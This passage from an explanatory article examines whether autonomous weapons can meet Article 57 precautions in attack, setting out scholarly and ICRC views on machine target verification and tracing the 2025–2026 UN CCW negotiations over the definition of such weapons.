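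The last option is to make the weapon break off whenever a strike would raise a question it can't resolve, for instance because civilians are nearby. This needs the least sophisticated judgement, but it would make the weapon much less useful. The rule covers damage to civilian property as well as harm to people, so a weapon that followed it strictly couldn't attack a tank parked against a farmer's barn.

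To break off, the weapon must also detect the barn, which a Harpy's radar receiver could not do. A designer who chooses this option therefore has to measure how often the weapon fails to detect civilians and their property, as well as how often it mistakes them for targets.

### An analysis, but not necessarily a human one

Several legal scholars think Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a person to perform it. Sari cites Tim McFarland, who finds no explicit requirement that people rather than software complete the steps of targeting. William Boothby calls the provision "agnostic" about who or what takes the precautions. Marco Sassòli writes that the rules are addressed to people, but that planners may be far from the attack in time and place if they set its parameters and make sure the machine has the information it needs.

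On this view, people remain responsible for the attack, just as a general remains responsible for checks that junior officers carry out. But a general can question a junior officer about the evidence, while a classifier may provide only a score.

Damian Copeland, another legal scholar, objects that some of the rules use words for human thought. The Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian "in case of doubt", and it is unclear what it would mean for a missile to doubt. Sari answers that a weapon can follow the rule without doubting, by holding its fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level.

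Setting a minimum confidence level works only if the confidence figure is the chance that the target is lawful, which a classifier's score usually isn't. Where real targets are rare, even a high-scoring match can fail Norway's more-likely-than-not standard. Whoever sets the level therefore needs an estimate, from a source other than the weapon, of how common real targets are in the area.

The two sides differ less on what commanders should do than on principle. Sari holds that, other things being equal, people must take part in verification if they can feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine. The ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. Both would probably tell a commander with a working video link and ten spare minutes to look at the target.

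Sari and the ICRC disagree about cases where the attacker would lose the target if a person checked it first. Sari would allow the machine to do all four parts of verification if it is reliable enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. The ICRC would not, however good the machine became. This disagreement will matter more as machines improve, because the ICRC will no longer be able to base its case on machine errors.

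### Whether an unambiguous description would be enough

The test compares the match set with what the commander intended to attack, not with what the commander may lawfully attack. An unambiguous description can therefore lead to an unlawful attack, such as one on a busy petrol station. To bring the test closer to Article 57, the condition for enemy fighters must also cover objects, so that at every moment the match set contains only what the law then allows the commander to attack.

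A description would largely satisfy the ICRC if it met this condition and people had established beforehand that it did. They would need to know what could enter the area, how the sensor would respond to it, and whether its legal status could change. The ICRC comes close to stating this test when it calls an attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes.

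In Sari's view, the same description would make the weapon's task after launch much easier. If everything the weapon can accept is a lawful target, then a match also confirms that the object is a lawful target. The weapon still has to make that match at the time of the strike, so a description that was unambiguous earlier does not complete verification.

On either view, meeting the condition is not enough to make an attack lawful, because the condition covers only what the weapon aims at. An attack on a lawful target, such as an enemy radar on a school roof, may still be unlawful because of the harm it would cause nearby.

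The law is looser than the test in one respect. A description fails the test if it has a single false match, but Article 57 allows an attacker to go ahead with some remaining doubt after doing everything feasible to verify the target. If each match has a 99 per cent chance of being right, each strike might count as reasonably certain, yet the attacker should expect one wrong strike in every 100. Article 57 applies to each target separately, so a long campaign can produce many wrong strikes without any single decision looking careless.

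### The UN dispute over the word "identify"

States have been debating similar questions at the United Nations, in a group of government experts. The group met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. According to a UN transcript of the opening of the final session, the chair reminded delegates that their task was to formulate "by consensus a set of elements of an instrument". The group first had to describe the weapons in question, and it repeatedly changed one verb in that description.

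| Draft | What the weapon can do without a person | Effect of a person's choice of targets |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | "select and engage" | No paragraph 1A yet |
| 18 December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage" | Setting the parameters does not exclude a weapon from the definition |
| 5 June 2026 | "identify, select, and engage" | As before, but determining the specific target or group of targets excludes it |

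In May 2025 the chair dropped "identify" from the definition because selecting a target normally includes identifying it. According to Sari, many delegations at the September session welcomed the shorter wording because it left fewer loopholes. Others said identifying and selecting were separate stages, and feared the definition would cover weapons the group had not meant to include.

Adding "identify" could narrow the definition because a weapon has to do all three things by itself to qualify. A government could have a person approve the machine's proposals and then claim that the machine did not select its targets. The group also did not agree on what "identify" meant. Sari finds five senses in the debates, from detecting an object to classifying it in law. A proposal in September 2025 would have defined it as scanning for potential targets and matching them to a stored profile, but the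 December draft restored the verb without the definition.

That draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), introduced paragraph 1A so that a government could not deny that a drone was autonomous on the grounds that a person had told it to look for tanks. But some delegations worried that the paragraph would cover ordinary homing missiles, so the group added an exclusion in March 2026. In the June version, a weapon falls outside the definition when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

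Sari wants to drop "identify" but keep 1A, because 1A draws the line at the choice of a particular target, which is also where the fourth part of verification lies. That line is sensible, but it has the same weakness as the American definitions, because it depends on what a person decided, regardless of what the weapon's match set contains. If a missile can't tell the chosen group of aircraft from another one nearby, Article 57 still applies to it, but a new treaty on autonomous weapons might not.

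The June draft also did not settle the argument between Sari and the ICRC. Paragraph 12A called for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human", which could mean that a person must be accountable for the assessment, as Sari prefers, or that a person must carry it out, as the ICRC believes.

### What survived in the final report

The experts finished negotiating in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that 128 countries agreed on the text. It was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement.

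Paragraph 1A appears to have stayed in the draft under another number. In a UN transcript that seems to come from the final session, a speaker, evidently the chair, explains that "specific group of targets" in the second sentence of "para 25" means a group that the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A class of targets within which the weapon finds its own targets falls under the first sentence, and doesn't take the weapon out of the definition. Both halves of 1A were therefore still in the draft at that point, though the wording may have changed afterwards.

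The chair's explanation distinguishes "those nine tanks" from "any tank", but it does not settle whether a formation that has scattered among other tanks is still the group the attackers determined.

"Identify" was probably kept as well. The chair used all three verbs, and so does the UN's description of these weapons in Fakti.bg's *UN begins debate on “killer robots”*, a report from the November conference.

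Other parts did not survive. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version affirms the need for human control and judgement, but that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The group removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. This is a serious loss for Sari's approach, which allows people to delegate a verification task only if they can predict how the machine will perform it and account for the result afterwards. The June draft included such a standard.

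### The November 2026 decision

The convention's member states met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Early on 21 November, they agreed to a two-year process in which government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

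The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The conference president said the talks would clarify which weapons the law of war allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. Delegations could also use the talks to decide whether a person must make the legal assessment, which the June draft left unclear.

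Most states want binding rules. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly backed negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But the vote does not bind the Geneva conference, which decides by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate on states that exploited this practice. Unless it changes, the same few states could block a binding text in 2028.
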